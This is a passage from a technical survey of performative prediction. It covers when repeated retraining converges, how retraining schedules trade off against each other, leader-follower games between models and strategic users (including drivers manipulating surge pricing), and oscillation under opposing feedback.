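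Because ε has no sign, the condition does not distinguish opposing responses from reinforcing ones. Smaller steps can make retraining converge when the opposing response is strong. If k = −1.5 and the model moves a tenth of the way to its new best fit each time, its distance from the stable point is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.75, so it converges. With a reinforcing response of k = 1.5, the model moves away from the stable point at any step size. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that gradient descent also converges for every ε below γ/β with a suitable step size, and that no choice of step sizes guarantees convergence at or above that limit.

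### What fails without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption. For strong convexity, they use the loss βyθ, which is linear in θ, and restrict θ to between −0.5 and 0.5. The outcome y is εθ. If the deployed θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −0.5. Deploying −0.5 makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at 0.5. Retraining alternates between the two ends forever, however small ε is, because a linear loss has its minimum at one end of the range and a change in the sign of y moves it to the other.

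If the loss is curved but has a sharp kink, a small shift in the data can also cause a large jump in the retrained parameter. In one example, ε = 0.1 makes the parameter alternate between 2 and −5. If the loss is smooth and curved but ε reaches the limit, the parameter can drift. With squared loss and an outcome of 1 + θ, each retraining raises the prediction by 1, and no stable point exists.

The last counterexample has no finite sensitivity. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0, with a squared error of 1 each time, while a constant prediction of one half would have a squared error of 0.25. Farina and Perdomo argue that such jumps are common because institutions often act on cutoffs. For example, a school may give extra help only to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set figure, so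 a tiny change in the prediction can change what happens to a student.

### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues tested the condition on realistic data by simulating a bank. They trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict default from the records of 18,357 borrowers, about 45 per cent of whom had defaulted. After each deployment, the simulated borrowers adjusted three of their ten recorded features to look safer: use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real-estate loans. Each adjustment equalled ε times the model's weight on the feature. The borrowers' actual likelihood of default stayed the same.

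The researchers added a penalty on large weights, which gave the loss a curvature γ of about 0.054. With β at least 2, the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values they tried for full retraining, only 0.01 met this condition. For gradient descent they used an earlier, stricter condition, which none of their values met. Both methods still converged at small values of ε and diverged at large ones. In a version with two features, the diverging runs oscillated.

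Brown and colleagues later used the same simulator with borrowers who react at different times, and retraining converged at ε = 25, roughly 900 times the guaranteed limit. The theorem allows for the worst direction of change at every data point, while these borrowers changed three features in a regular way. A loop that violates the condition may therefore be stable, and the condition is of little use for predicting when retraining will stop converging.

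### Environments with memory

To account for the time people take to respond, Brown and colleagues replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from the current one and the deployed model. They call the map ε-jointly sensitive if two populations that start a round a distance d apart, and face models a distance h apart, end the round at most ε(d + h) apart. If ε is below 1, a population that keeps facing the same model settles into one resting distribution, whatever its starting point.

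The goal of retraining is now a stable pair of a model and a distribution. Deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged, and retraining on the distribution leaves the model unchanged.

The new convergence condition takes one more step than the old one. Retraining on two populations a distance d apart gives models at most (β/γ)d apart. By the end of the next round, the populations can differ by εd because of their past and by a further ε(β/γ)d because of the models. The factor per round is therefore ε(1 + β/γ), which is below 1 if

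ε < 1/(1 + β/γ)

For squared loss, the limit on ε drops from 1 to 1/2 because the environment has memory. As in the first section's worked example, memory raises the eventual effect of a one-unit change in the model from ε to ε/(1 − ε). Requiring this long-run effect to be below γ/β gives exactly the condition of Brown and colleagues. The original theorem still holds if one measures the response after the environment has settled.

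Joint sensitivity, ε, is less useful in slow environments because it combines two things in a single number: how much of the old distribution persists and how strongly people respond to the model. Under the first section's rule, which Brown and colleagues call geometric decay, a share δ of the response arrives in each round. If δ is 0.1, nine tenths of the old distribution carries over, so ε is at least 0.9 and the theorem gives no guarantee, even if people hardly react to the model.

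Using separate constants for memory and for the model's effect solves this problem. If a fraction m of any difference between populations carries over and a one-unit change in the model adds r, the same argument gives a factor of m + rβ/γ. Under geometric decay, m is 1 − δ and r is δ times the sensitivity of the final response, so the factor is below 1 whenever that sensitivity is below γ/β. Under this condition, slow adaptation delays convergence but does not prevent it.

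Brown and colleagues prove that when groups hear about new models at different times, retraining in every round converges under the original condition, ε < γ/β, because every group eventually gives the same response to the same model.

### Waiting for the environment to settle

If memory blurs the response to each model, an operator could hold the model fixed until the population settles and only then retrain. This is delayed retraining. The first section's worked example, in which the outcome levels off at 5 when ε = 0.4, shows what it gains and what it costs. Its rule is

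new s = 1 + εs + εθ

An operator who retrains every round sets θ to the latest s, so the outcome becomes 1 + 0.8s and its distance from 5 shrinks by 20% each round.

If the operator instead waits between retrainings, θ stays fixed and the outcome settles at (1 + 0.4θ)/0.6, which is two thirds as far from 5 as θ is. Each retraining followed by a full wait therefore multiplies the distance from 5 by 2/3. A wait of w rounds multiplies it by 2/3 + (1/3) × 0.4^w, since the unsettled part shrinks to 0.4 of its size each round. The table shows how long the outcome takes to get from 1 to within 0.05 of the resting point.

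| Rounds between retrainings | Error remaining after each wait | Retrainings needed | Rounds elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 72% | 14 | 27 |
| 3 | 69% | 12 | 35 |
| 5 | 67% | 11 | 54 |

Waiting longer between deployments reduces the number of retrainings but takes more time. Most of the reduction comes from waiting a second round, because this environment completes 60 per cent of its remaining adjustment in each round. Waiting more than five rounds would still require 11 retrainings.

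The more slowly the environment responds, the more an operator gains by waiting between retrainings. In the loop from the first section with k = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, only a tenth of the response arrives per round. Retraining every round reduces the error to 1 per cent of its initial value in 90 rounds, with 90 retrainings. Retraining every ten rounds takes 117 rounds but only 12 retrainings. If retraining is expensive, the operator can save 87 per cent of the cost by taking 30 per cent longer.

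Simulations by Brown and colleagues show the same trade-off. They gave three groups of borrowers the same initial records, then had one group react to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. At ε = 1 and ε = 25, retraining every third round needed fewer retrainings than retraining every round. But retraining every round took fewer rounds overall in every setting they tried.

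At both of these values, accuracy levelled off long before the parameters did, so an operator who cares only about accuracy could stop retraining early. At ε = 75, accuracy rose much more slowly under delayed retraining because each poor model stayed in use for three rounds. Waiting also did little to improve fairness between the groups. Over the first ten rounds at ε = 25, the first group to react received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the last under constant retraining, and 2.09 per cent more under delayed retraining.

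These examples all have reinforcing responses. With strong opposing responses, waiting can make matters worse, as the section on oscillation explains.

### One gradient step or many

Full retraining requires enough data to find the best fit. In practice, samples arrive gradually, and the operator has to decide how many to collect before the next release. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules. Greedy deployment takes one sample, makes one gradient step and releases the result. Lazy deployment makes many gradient steps on data collected while the same model is deployed, then replaces it. Both converge to the stable point if ε < γ/β.

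Lazy deployment needs fewer releases than greedy deployment but more samples. To reach an expected squared distance of 0.0001 from the stable point, ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 samples and 10,000 releases. A lazy schedule that collects on the order of n² samples between the previous release and the nth needs only about 100 releases, but guaranteeing the same accuracy can take up to a million samples. Schedules that grow faster need even fewer releases, and the number of samples falls back towards 10,000.

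Strong feedback slows greedy deployment the most. Each step pulls the model towards the best fit with strength γ, while the shifting data can pull it away with strength up to εβ. The number of releases needed to converge grows with the inverse square of the difference, γ − εβ. With β = γ = 1, a sensitivity ε of 0.2 raises that number by about half compared with no feedback, and a sensitivity of 0.9 raises it a hundredfold. Between lazy releases the data do not change, so the inner steps converge at full strength whatever ε is.

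Experiments confirm the pattern. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated the mean of a variable whose true mean was 10 + εθ, where θ was the released estimate. Greedy deployment did better when ε was small, and lazy deployment did better when ε was large. In the credit simulator, greedy deployment also did better at ε = 0.001. At ε = 100, far outside the guaranteed range, lazy deployment got much closer to the stable point with the same number of samples, and the schedules whose intervals between deployments grew fastest did best. The million-sample figure above is therefore an upper bound and a poor guide to which schedule uses fewer samples under strong feedback.

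The analysis assumes that the population responds fully to each release before the next sample arrives. This is a strong assumption for greedy deployment, which may release thousands of versions a day. If the population responds slowly, most of those releases would have little effect on the next sample, and the data would reflect a blend of many past versions.

### Searching for the optimum while the data still carry the past

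None of these schedules is designed to find the performative optimum. In the coin example, the gradient computed in training is zero at θ = 0.25 because the forecast fits the current data. The operator has to deploy different models and compare their losses to discover that a larger θ would do better. Deploying θ = 0.35 gives an average loss of 0.1835, and θ = 0.15 gives 0.2035. The estimated slope is therefore −0.1, which means that increasing θ towards the optimum lowers the loss. Methods that estimate slopes from observed losses alone are called derivative-free.

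Just after a trial model is deployed, people still behave partly as they did under the previous model. The loss measured then reflects responses to both models, which biases comparisons between trial models. An operator can remove this bias by waiting for the population to settle, but would normally discard the samples that arrive in the meantime.

*Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (Liu, Li and Wai, 2023) addresses this waste with an algorithm that uses every sample, including those from the adjustment period, and accumulates them into one estimate of the slope. Its two shrinking step sizes balance how fast the parameters update against how fast the bias falls. As in the last section, the state of the population follows a Markov chain that the deployed model influences.

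The loss need not be convex. To bring the expected squared slope of the performative risk below a target ε (here an accuracy, not a sensitivity), the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For a target of 0.01, that is about a million samples, before constants. The method uses samples efficiently but still has to expose people to trial models, some of which will be worse than the current one.

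Kehrenberg and colleagues note that an operator who understands the environment well enough to simulate it can run the whole sequence of retrainings and responses offline and deploy only the final model. This reduces deployments, waiting time and harm to users, but any error in the simulator carries over into that model.

### When outside change moves the target

The schedules so far approach a stable point that does not move. In Lee and Zrnic's partially performative setting, introduced in the first section, changes in the outside data move that point.

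An outside share α of the data weakens the feedback by a factor of 1 − α, so the convergence condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). If half of the data come from outside, the limit on the sensitivity ε doubles. When the share varies, the guarantee requires the condition to hold at the smallest α.

Feedback also amplifies outside change. In the two-equation loop, the stable point is αp/(1 − (1 − α)k), where p is the value the outside data alone would justify. With α = 0.25 and no feedback, a one-unit change in p moves the stable point by 0.25. With k = 0.8 it moves by 0.625, because the model's first adjustment shifts the rest of the data in the same direction. Lee and Zrnic prove a bound of the same form for many parameters. A model can therefore move a lot after a modest outside shock, even though the loop is stable.

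Lee and Zrnic tested retraining on the records of 30,000 credit-card holders, with simulated strategic responses. When the outside data, which do not react to the model, jumped at random in every round, retraining did best if their share faded quickly. When the outside data were constant, the ranking reversed, and a model trained entirely on them did best.

The choice of schedule also matters when the stable point moves. The bound for lazy deployment grows with the total distance the stable point travels. For greedy deployment, Lee and Zrnic can guarantee that the average extra loss vanishes only if the stable point's movements die out faster than 1/t, where t counts the rounds. Greedy deployment's step size shrinks like 1/t, so the model becomes less able to follow the stable point as it moves. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap between the guarantees for the two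 schedules.

### A guarantee without conditions on the environment

Farina and Perdomo drop every assumption about how people respond. Their result applies to any no-regret algorithm. Regret is an algorithm's extra loss compared with the best single model chosen after seeing all the data. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero for every possible sequence of data. Suitable versions of gradient descent have this property when the loss is convex.

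The theorem concerns a mixture of models. After T rounds, the operator keeps all T versions and draws one at random for each prediction. The mixture is nearly stable, meaning no single model would have a much lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. The possible improvement is at most the regret divided by T.

The proof is short. In each round, the sample is a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model produces, so the differences between sampled and expected losses average out to zero. This leaves only the algorithm's regret, which is small by assumption. The proof does not depend on the size or smoothness of the response.

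The cutoff example, in which ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1, illustrates the result. Training on all past outcomes instead of only the latest averages out these swings. If the first prediction is 0, the predictions run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and approach one half, which is also the performative optimum.

Over T rounds, the possible improvement shrinks roughly as log(T)/T for strongly convex losses and as 1/√T for merely convex ones. After 10,000 rounds these are about 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is sufficiently above 1. This puts it in the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

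The guarantee extends to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which covers slow groups, geometric decay and outside change. For this case, Farina and Perdomo call a sequence of deployed models stable if, on average over the rounds, the models did about as well as the best fixed model would have done on the same data.

A sequence can be stable in this sense while the environment keeps changing. In the cutoff example, the predictions settle but the outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1 forever. A population could also drift to an extreme, and the sequence would still count as stable if the model kept up, because the comparison takes the observed data as given and does not account for what people would have done under a different model. Farina and Perdomo say that their theorem explains why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops, but it shows only that the operator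 would have no reason in hindsight to prefer another fixed model.

Averaging over all past data also makes the model adapt more slowly with every round, which is how a filter in the last section's spam example would lose control. A no-regret guarantee would still compare that filter only with fixed filters facing the same large volume of spam.

### Large networks and unknown sensitivity

The main objection to the convergence theorems is that they assume a strongly convex loss and a known sensitivity ε, and an operator of a large neural network has neither. The loss of such a network has many local minima, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. Because ε measures the response per unit of distance between parameters, it relies on a distance that is a poor measure of how differently users experience two models.

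Some relaxations of the convexity condition help simpler models but don't remove the valleys in a deep network's loss. Lee and Zrnic show that the loss needs to be strongly convex only on average over the data, not at each data point. The result therefore covers ordinary linear regression, where the loss on a single example is flat in many directions but the average loss over a varied data set is not. Penalizing large parameters, as in the credit simulation, also adds curvature, but it pulls the model away from the best fit.

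Farina and Perdomo's theorem doesn't assume convexity, but it requires an algorithm with low regret, and the algorithms they list achieve low regret for convex losses or close relatives. Keeping thousands of versions of a large network to choose from at random would also take a lot of storage. They mention a follow-up paper in which they find stable mixtures with few deployments. They also cite *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, by Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), as one of two works that prove convergence under a different continuity condition on the distribution map.

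Liu, Li and Wai cover non-convex losses, but they guarantee only a point where the performative risk is nearly flat, which could be a poor local solution. Derivative-free methods also scale badly with the number of parameters. Lee and Zrnic prove a bound for a related method with convex risk, in which the average extra loss per round is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the square root of the number of rounds. A model with a million parameters would need on the order of a trillion rounds before this bound became informative. The approach is more realistic for tuning a handful of settings, such as the weight a recommender gives to novelty, than for training the network's parameters.

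The sensitivity is hard to measure even for simple models. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They advise reading their theorems as conditional statements that plain retraining is sensible if the world reacts weakly enough to the model and to its own past.

An operator can estimate whether the loop will converge without knowing the constants by measuring how much each retraining changes the predictions. If one retraining changes the average prediction by 4 points and the next by 3, the factor per round is about 0.75, and the changes should shrink toward zero. This also works for networks because it compares predictions rather than parameters. However, the factor depends on both the strength and the speed of the response. In the first section's loop, a factor of 0.95 could come from a moderate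 response that arrives slowly (k = 0.5, δ = 0.1) or from a response close to the threshold that arrives quickly (k = 0.9, δ = 0.5). If the response grew by half, the first loop would stay stable, but the second would start to drift.

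## Which side adapts faster decides which equilibrium is reached

The convergence conditions in the last section assume that people respond to a model according to a fixed rule. But people who repeatedly interact with a model that retrains within hours may learn to act differently from people who face a model that stays unchanged for a year, because their behaviour determines what the fast model does next. The relative speed of the two sides can then change which equilibrium is reached, as well as the path to it.

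### Leaders, followers and best responses

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower moves after seeing the leader's choice. The follower's best response is the action that minimizes its own loss given that choice. A leader who can predict this response picks the action that minimizes the leader's loss after the follower responds. These two actions form a Stackelberg equilibrium, which can change if the two sides swap roles.

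Research on strategic classification, where people alter their data to get a favourable decision, has traditionally treated the decision-maker as the leader. A bank deploys a lending model, for instance, and applicants then open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the roles depend on how quickly each side updates. The faster side has time to reach its best response before the slower side updates again, so the slower side judges each choice by results that already reflect that response. It therefore does best to choose the action that gives the best results once the faster side has responded, which is the leader's problem. A proactive decision-maker, which updates more slowly than the people it classifies, therefore leads, while a reactive one, which updates faster, follows.

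### What the two convergence results assume

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. In each epoch the slower side moves once, and the faster side then makes a fixed number of updates. They assume that each side always has a single best response and that each order of play has a single equilibrium.

In the proactive case, the people (agents) must be no-regret learners against whichever model is in place. The decision-maker uses a derivative-free method, deploying one trial model per epoch and measuring its loss once the agents have adapted. If the loss after adaptation is convex and doesn't change too steeply, the decision-maker's average extra loss, compared with its own equilibrium, shrinks like √d/T^(1/4) for d parameters and T epochs. With one parameter and 10,000 epochs, this rate gives 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

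This equilibrium is the performative optimum described in the last section. Being slow isn't enough to reach it, since a slow operator who only retrains can at best expect to settle at a stable point.

The epochs can be fairly short. If the agents follow the gradient of a sufficiently curved loss and start each epoch where they ended the last, a constant number of updates per epoch preserves the rate. For example, 45 updates are enough when the smoothness constant is ten times the curvature constant and the agents use half the largest permitted step size.

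In the reactive case, the decision-maker can use ordinary retraining, provided that it converges to the best fit between any two moves by the agents. The agents' average loss, measured after the model has reacted, must approach the lowest that any fixed action would have given. They can achieve this by trial and error, without knowing how the model works, if their options are bounded and small changes in action have limited effects. Their actions must also vary continuously with what they have observed. Both sides' average losses then approach their values at the agents' equilibrium. The proof lets the number of model updates per epoch go to infinity and gives no rate of convergence.

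### A regression in which both sides gain

Zrnic and colleagues work out both equilibria for linear regression. In the simplest version, a feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the true outcome equals the feature exactly. Every agent wants a high prediction and can raise the recorded feature by up to B, the manipulation budget. If they all raise it by μ and the model gives the feature a weight of θ, the decision-maker's loss is

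½[(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²]

The first term is the loss from underweighting genuine differences, and the second is the loss from treating the false part as real. For a given μ, the best weight is θ = 1/(1 + μ²). The agents' loss is −μθ, the negative of the average boost to their predictions.

Let B be 2. If the decision-maker leads, the agents take the weight as given. Any positive weight rewards every extra unit of manipulation, so they use the whole budget. The decision-maker's best choice is then θ = 1/5.

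If the agents lead, they have to account for the weight falling as they manipulate more. Their boost is μ/(1 + μ²), which is 0.4 at μ = 0.5, peaks at 0.5 when μ = 1, and falls to 0.4 at μ = 2, so they choose μ = 1 and the model's weight settles at one half.

| Leader | Manipulation μ | Weight θ | Decision-maker's loss | Agents' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
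| Agents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

Both sides gain when the model adapts faster than the agents, because the agents then have a reason to manipulate the feature less. When they do, the feature is more informative, so the model gives it more weight and the agents get a larger boost from less manipulation. If the model is slow, the agents don't get this benefit from holding back, because the weight stays the same whatever they do.

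The difference vanishes for budgets of 1 or less, because the boost keeps rising up to μ = 1 and the agents therefore use the whole budget under either order. The gap is much wider with a budget of 10. A leading decision-maker would have to cut the weight to about 0.01, for a loss of 0.495 and a boost of only 0.10, while the outcome with the agents leading is the same as for a budget of 2.

The example depends on a model with no intercept, the constant that most regressions add to every prediction. An intercept could cancel a uniform shift completely, so the decision-maker's loss would be zero whichever side led. For logistic regression, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead, whatever the original data look like. This result is less sensitive to the intercept because only people whose true label is negative manipulate their features, so no constant can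 cancel the manipulation.

### Simulated classifiers

They also simulated logistic regression with 100 data points over 50,000 epochs. The slower side estimated slopes from its losses, and the faster side used gradient descent.

In one set of runs, the agents had a fixed budget and the faster side made 200 updates per epoch. With a budget of 2, when 10 or 50 per cent of people had a positive label, both sides did clearly better if the agents led. At 90 per cent the two equilibria coincided, perhaps because only a tenth of the population was manipulating. With a budget of 1, the equilibria coincided at all three rates. Even where the equilibria coincided, both sides generally did better with the agents leading at any finite number of epochs.

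The other set had 100 updates per epoch and gave agents a cost that grew with the square of the manipulation. When the cost parameter was low, both sides again did better when the agents led. With a cost parameter 20 times as high, the gap shrank, and at a positive rate of 90 per cent it disappeared. However, the simulated agents could lead effectively because their updates took the model's reaction into account.

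### Drivers who logged off together

Ride-hailing drivers have exploited how quickly a pricing algorithm reacts. Uber adds a surge fee to a base cost. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* describes how this fee depends on current supply and demand, using trips from Reagan National Airport near Washington as an example. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* reports that Uber and Lyft drivers in the airport's waiting lot, which fills with 120 to 150 drivers, switched off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. The software detected a shortage and raised the fare, and the drivers came back online to collect it. Youn and Theodorou (2019), in *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*, quote a driver who put the surges at $10 to $19.

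The practice was older than that report. Zrnic and colleagues take the case from Möhlmann and Zalmanson's *Hands on the Wheel* (2017), which studies how drivers resist management by algorithm. The study used interviews in New York and London and 1,012 forum posts, according to Warwick Business School's *Uber drivers found to be fighting back against their algorithmic management*. PBS quotes one post that urged drivers to stay logged off until the surge. This is good evidence that drivers tried the tactic, but it doesn't show how often they succeeded. Uber told Youn and Theodorou that the behaviour was not widespread and that it had technical safeguards against it.

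The drivers could not adapt faster than the pricing software, but they did not need to, because they profited by making one move and waiting for its predictable reaction. They had to act together, since a driver who logs off alone barely changes the supply.

### Agents who react only to the current model

The regression example has the same need for coordination. Suppose everyone manipulates by 1 and the weight is 0.5. If one person among thousands raises their manipulation to 2, they get a boost of 1.0 instead of 0.5, because a single person hardly affects the weight. If everyone does the same, the weight falls to 0.2 and each person's boost falls to 0.4. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the whole population with one collective action μ.

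A coordinated group can reach the same outcome if it reacts only to the current weight. As long as that weight is positive, a little more manipulation looks profitable, so the group moves past μ = 1 to μ = 2. The decision-maker's loss ends at 0.40 however fast the model adapts. Fast adaptation keeps the model at its best response to the agents, but the agents lead only if they judge their actions by the outcome after that response.

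Foresight makes no difference if the agents' loss is the exact opposite of the decision-maker's. At the model's best fit, a small change in θ has almost no effect on the decision-maker's loss or, therefore, on the agents' loss, so agents who ignore the model's reaction still move in the right direction. Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, study a competitive setting like this, where individuals also influence one another. They prove convergence when either the algorithm or the population responds instantly. In their simulations, the population shifted more with a slow classifier than with a fast one, and by an intermediate amount when the classifier and population adapted at equal speeds.

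Very far-sighted agents may violate the proactive result's assumption that people do what is best for them under the current model. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) points out that such agents may accept a loss now to mislead the learning algorithm and gain later. In *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024), both sides choose their learning algorithms based on long-run payoffs. When one side knows the game and the other knows it only partly, some games have no pure-strategy equilibrium that gives the less informed side its leader's payoff. An operator who doesn't know what users want could be in this position at any update speed. Such games may be the exception, since *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that an uninformed leader can learn effectively in most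 games.

A player can also gain the leader's advantage by planning ahead instead of adapting slowly. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that a player who plans ahead can secure almost its full leader's payoff against any no-regret learner, even when both sides move equally often. Real people probably fall somewhere between perfect planning and pure reaction. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites an argument by Jagadeesan and colleagues that models that assume perfectly informed agents are brittle, and that assuming noisy responses gives more robust conclusions about stability.

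### Speeds that are close together or misjudged

Both theorems allow the faster side as many updates as it needs. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) models competing retailers whose speeds can be closer together. A slow firm faces a rival that can reprice N times in each of the slow firm's pricing periods. The slow firm's new price competes with the rival's old price for 1/N of the period and with the rival's reaction for the rest. If customers arrive evenly, the slow firm gives that reaction a weight of 1 − 1/N when setting its price. The outcome lies between simultaneous play and full leadership.

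The same weights can be applied to the regression example with B = 2, if the agents are the slow side and each retraining reaches the best fit:

| Model updates per agent move | Weight on the reaction | Manipulation μ | Decision-maker's loss | Agents' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.41 | 0.33 | −0.47 |
| 7 | 86% | 1.18 | 0.29 | −0.49 |
| 28 | 96% | 1.04 | 0.26 | −0.50 |

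Updating a model twice as often as the agents adapt gives no advantage. When agents change their manipulation weekly, retraining the model daily achieves about 70 per cent of the possible reduction in loss, and retraining it every six hours, as in the first section, achieves over 90 per cent.

An update schedule can overstate how fast a system adapts. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large online retailers. Two could change prices within the hour, one did so daily and two weekly. When a weekly retailer changed a price, the two fastest retailers took about 48 to 72 hours to respond. Their response was therefore in place for only 57 to 71 per cent of the week, although hourly repricing would suggest over 99 per cent. In the regression example, agents go back to using their full budget once the weight falls below about 62 per cent, which is within that range.

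Platforms can misjudge the agents' speed as well. Zrnic and colleagues assume that a platform can estimate it by monitoring how fast the data shift, but a population that has finished adapting produces no shift, even if it could respond to a new model within a day. Agents may also choose their own speed. If both sides want to lead, each has a reason to wait for the other, and Zrnic and colleagues note that this could prevent any interaction.

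### A fast side that commits to a rule

The faster side acts as the follower only if it always chooses its best response. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) study a fast firm that commits to a lasting rule for reacting to its rival's price. By threatening to undercut the rival quickly, the fast firm can push it into charging more, even if the rival cares only about current profits. The fast firm can then earn more than its share of the profits from collusion. In their simulations with a rival that sets prices by a learning rule, prices converged rapidly to this outcome.

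An operator could make a similar threat in the regression example. Suppose the model starts each week with a weight of 0.99 and keeps it while average manipulation is at most 0.1, but otherwise ignores the feature for the rest of the week. Agents who comply get a boost of about 0.10. If the model updates every six hours, agents who manipulate by 2 get a large boost for only the first six hours, which averages 0.07 over the week, so they comply. The decision-maker's loss falls to 0.005. With daily updates, breaking the limit would give agents an average boost of 0.28, so the threat would fail.

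The operator also has to carry out the threat. Once the agents have manipulated by 2, ignoring the feature gives the operator a loss of 0.50, while retraining to a weight of 0.2 would give a loss of 0.40. A system that always retrains to the best fit therefore can't commit to ignoring the feature. Lyft made a similar commitment outside its pricing algorithm when it warned that it could remove drivers who tamper with surge prices.

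### Harms that neither loss counts

The finding that both sides gain when the agents lead does not cover people outside the game. At Reagan National, passengers paid the surge prices. In the spam example of Zrnic and colleagues, the agents' loss falls as people click on more of their messages, so a gain for the agents means more successful spam. The filter's loss includes the harm to recipients only as far as the operator's measure of error includes it.

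Zrnic and colleagues cite earlier work which found that leadership by the decision-maker also has social costs. They say the effects on the population of reversing the order are not yet fully understood, and they compare the two orders only for linear and logistic regression with simple agent objectives.

### Whether the test comes before or after people adapt

Relative speed also determines whether a forecast is scored on a population before or after people adapt to it. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues analyse forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025). Under slow deployment, people adapt to a forecast before it is tested, as with estimates of a drug's efficacy that change only after long clinical trials. Under rapid deployment, the forecast is tested before people adapt, as with congestion forecasts that change from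 minute to minute.

Let θ be the forecast probability minus one half, p the true probability minus one half, and π the value p would have without any forecast. If the population has no memory, its response is

new p = kθ + (1 − |k|)π

The expected squared error is (θ − p)² + ¼ − p², where p is the value for the population on which the forecast is tested. The term (θ − p)² measures how wrong the forecast is, and ¼ − p² measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

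Suppose a drug would cure 60 per cent of patients without any forecast, and a placebo effect gives k = 0.2. Under slow deployment, the forecast with the lowest error is 63.3 per cent, which raises the true cure rate to 60.7 per cent. As in the last section's coin example, exaggerating reduces the error because it makes the outcome easier to predict. If the test came before patients responded, a provider concerned only with the current forecast would say 60 per cent, and the cure rate would stay at 60. Tsoy and colleagues see both a benefit and a harm in the exaggeration, since more patients recover but the most effective drug may be harder to identify.

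Rapid deployment removes this incentive only for a short-sighted provider. A provider that weights each period's loss at 90 per cent of the previous period's would settle on a forecast of 62.9 per cent and a cure rate of 60.6 per cent, close to the result under slow deployment.

For traffic, k is negative. If, without forecasts, road A would be the less busy of two roads 60 per cent of the time, then with k = −0.2 the best slow forecast is 55.7 per cent and the true figure becomes 56.9 per cent, so the roads share traffic more equally. Rapid forecasts also even out traffic when drivers respond weakly. When drivers respond strongly, the forecasts that minimise long-run error make traffic swing between the two roads.

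## Oscillation: opposing responses, delays and comparable speeds

Drivers who respond strongly to forecasts can make traffic swing between two roads, as in the last section's example. Such swings occur when the environment shifts in the opposite direction to a change in the model, so that k is negative. Whether they die out depends on how fast the model and the environment change, how far each retraining moves the model, and how old the feedback is.

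### Overshooting without delay

In the smooth equations, θ' = a(s − θ) and s' = b(kθ − s), the loop settles for every negative k, at any speeds a and b. It passes the test from the spam example because the sum of the direct effects, −(a + b), is negative and the determinant, ab(1 − k), is positive.

To see how the loop settles, suppose that both variables change in proportion to e^(λt). Substituting this into the equations gives

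λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² − 4ab|k|)]

If the expression under the root is negative, λ is a complex number and the solution is a shrinking wave. The loop therefore overshoots repeatedly exactly when

(a − b)² < 4ab|k|

For k = −2, this holds when the ratio a/b lies between about 0.1 and 9.9. So a model with a timescale of one day will overshoot repeatedly if its users' timescale is between 2.4 hours and 9.9 days. The range widens as the response gets stronger. The last column of the table gives the size of each overshoot relative to the previous one when both sides are equally fast, which is the worst case.

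| k | Speed ratios with repeated overshoot | Each overshoot relative to the last, at equal speeds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.27 to 3.7 | 1% |
| −2 | 0.10 to 9.9 | 11% |
| −10 | 0.02 to 42 | 37% |

If one variable is much faster than the other, they no longer overshoot repeatedly, although a single overshoot can remain. Suppose that k = −2 and both variables start at 10. If the environment is much faster, s drops almost to −20 before the model has moved, and then both variables approach zero without crossing it again. If the model is much faster, the model follows s down to zero and neither variable overshoots.

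### The case against waiting

When the model is fully retrained in rounds, the loop is no longer guaranteed to settle. Each round multiplies the error by the factor from the first section, 1 − δ(1 − k), which is 1 − 3δ at k = −2. In a slow environment, where 30 per cent of the response arrives before the next retraining (δ = 0.3), the factor is 0.1, so one retraining removes 90 per cent of the error. If the operator waits for the full response (δ = 1), the factor is −2, so the error changes sign and doubles in size with every retraining.

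In the same environment, the loop moves from one case to the other when the operator leaves more rounds between retrainings, as the next table shows.

| Rounds between retrainings | Share of the response that has arrived | Factor per retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 51% | −0.53 |
| 3 | 66% | −0.97 |
| 4 | 76% | −1.28 |
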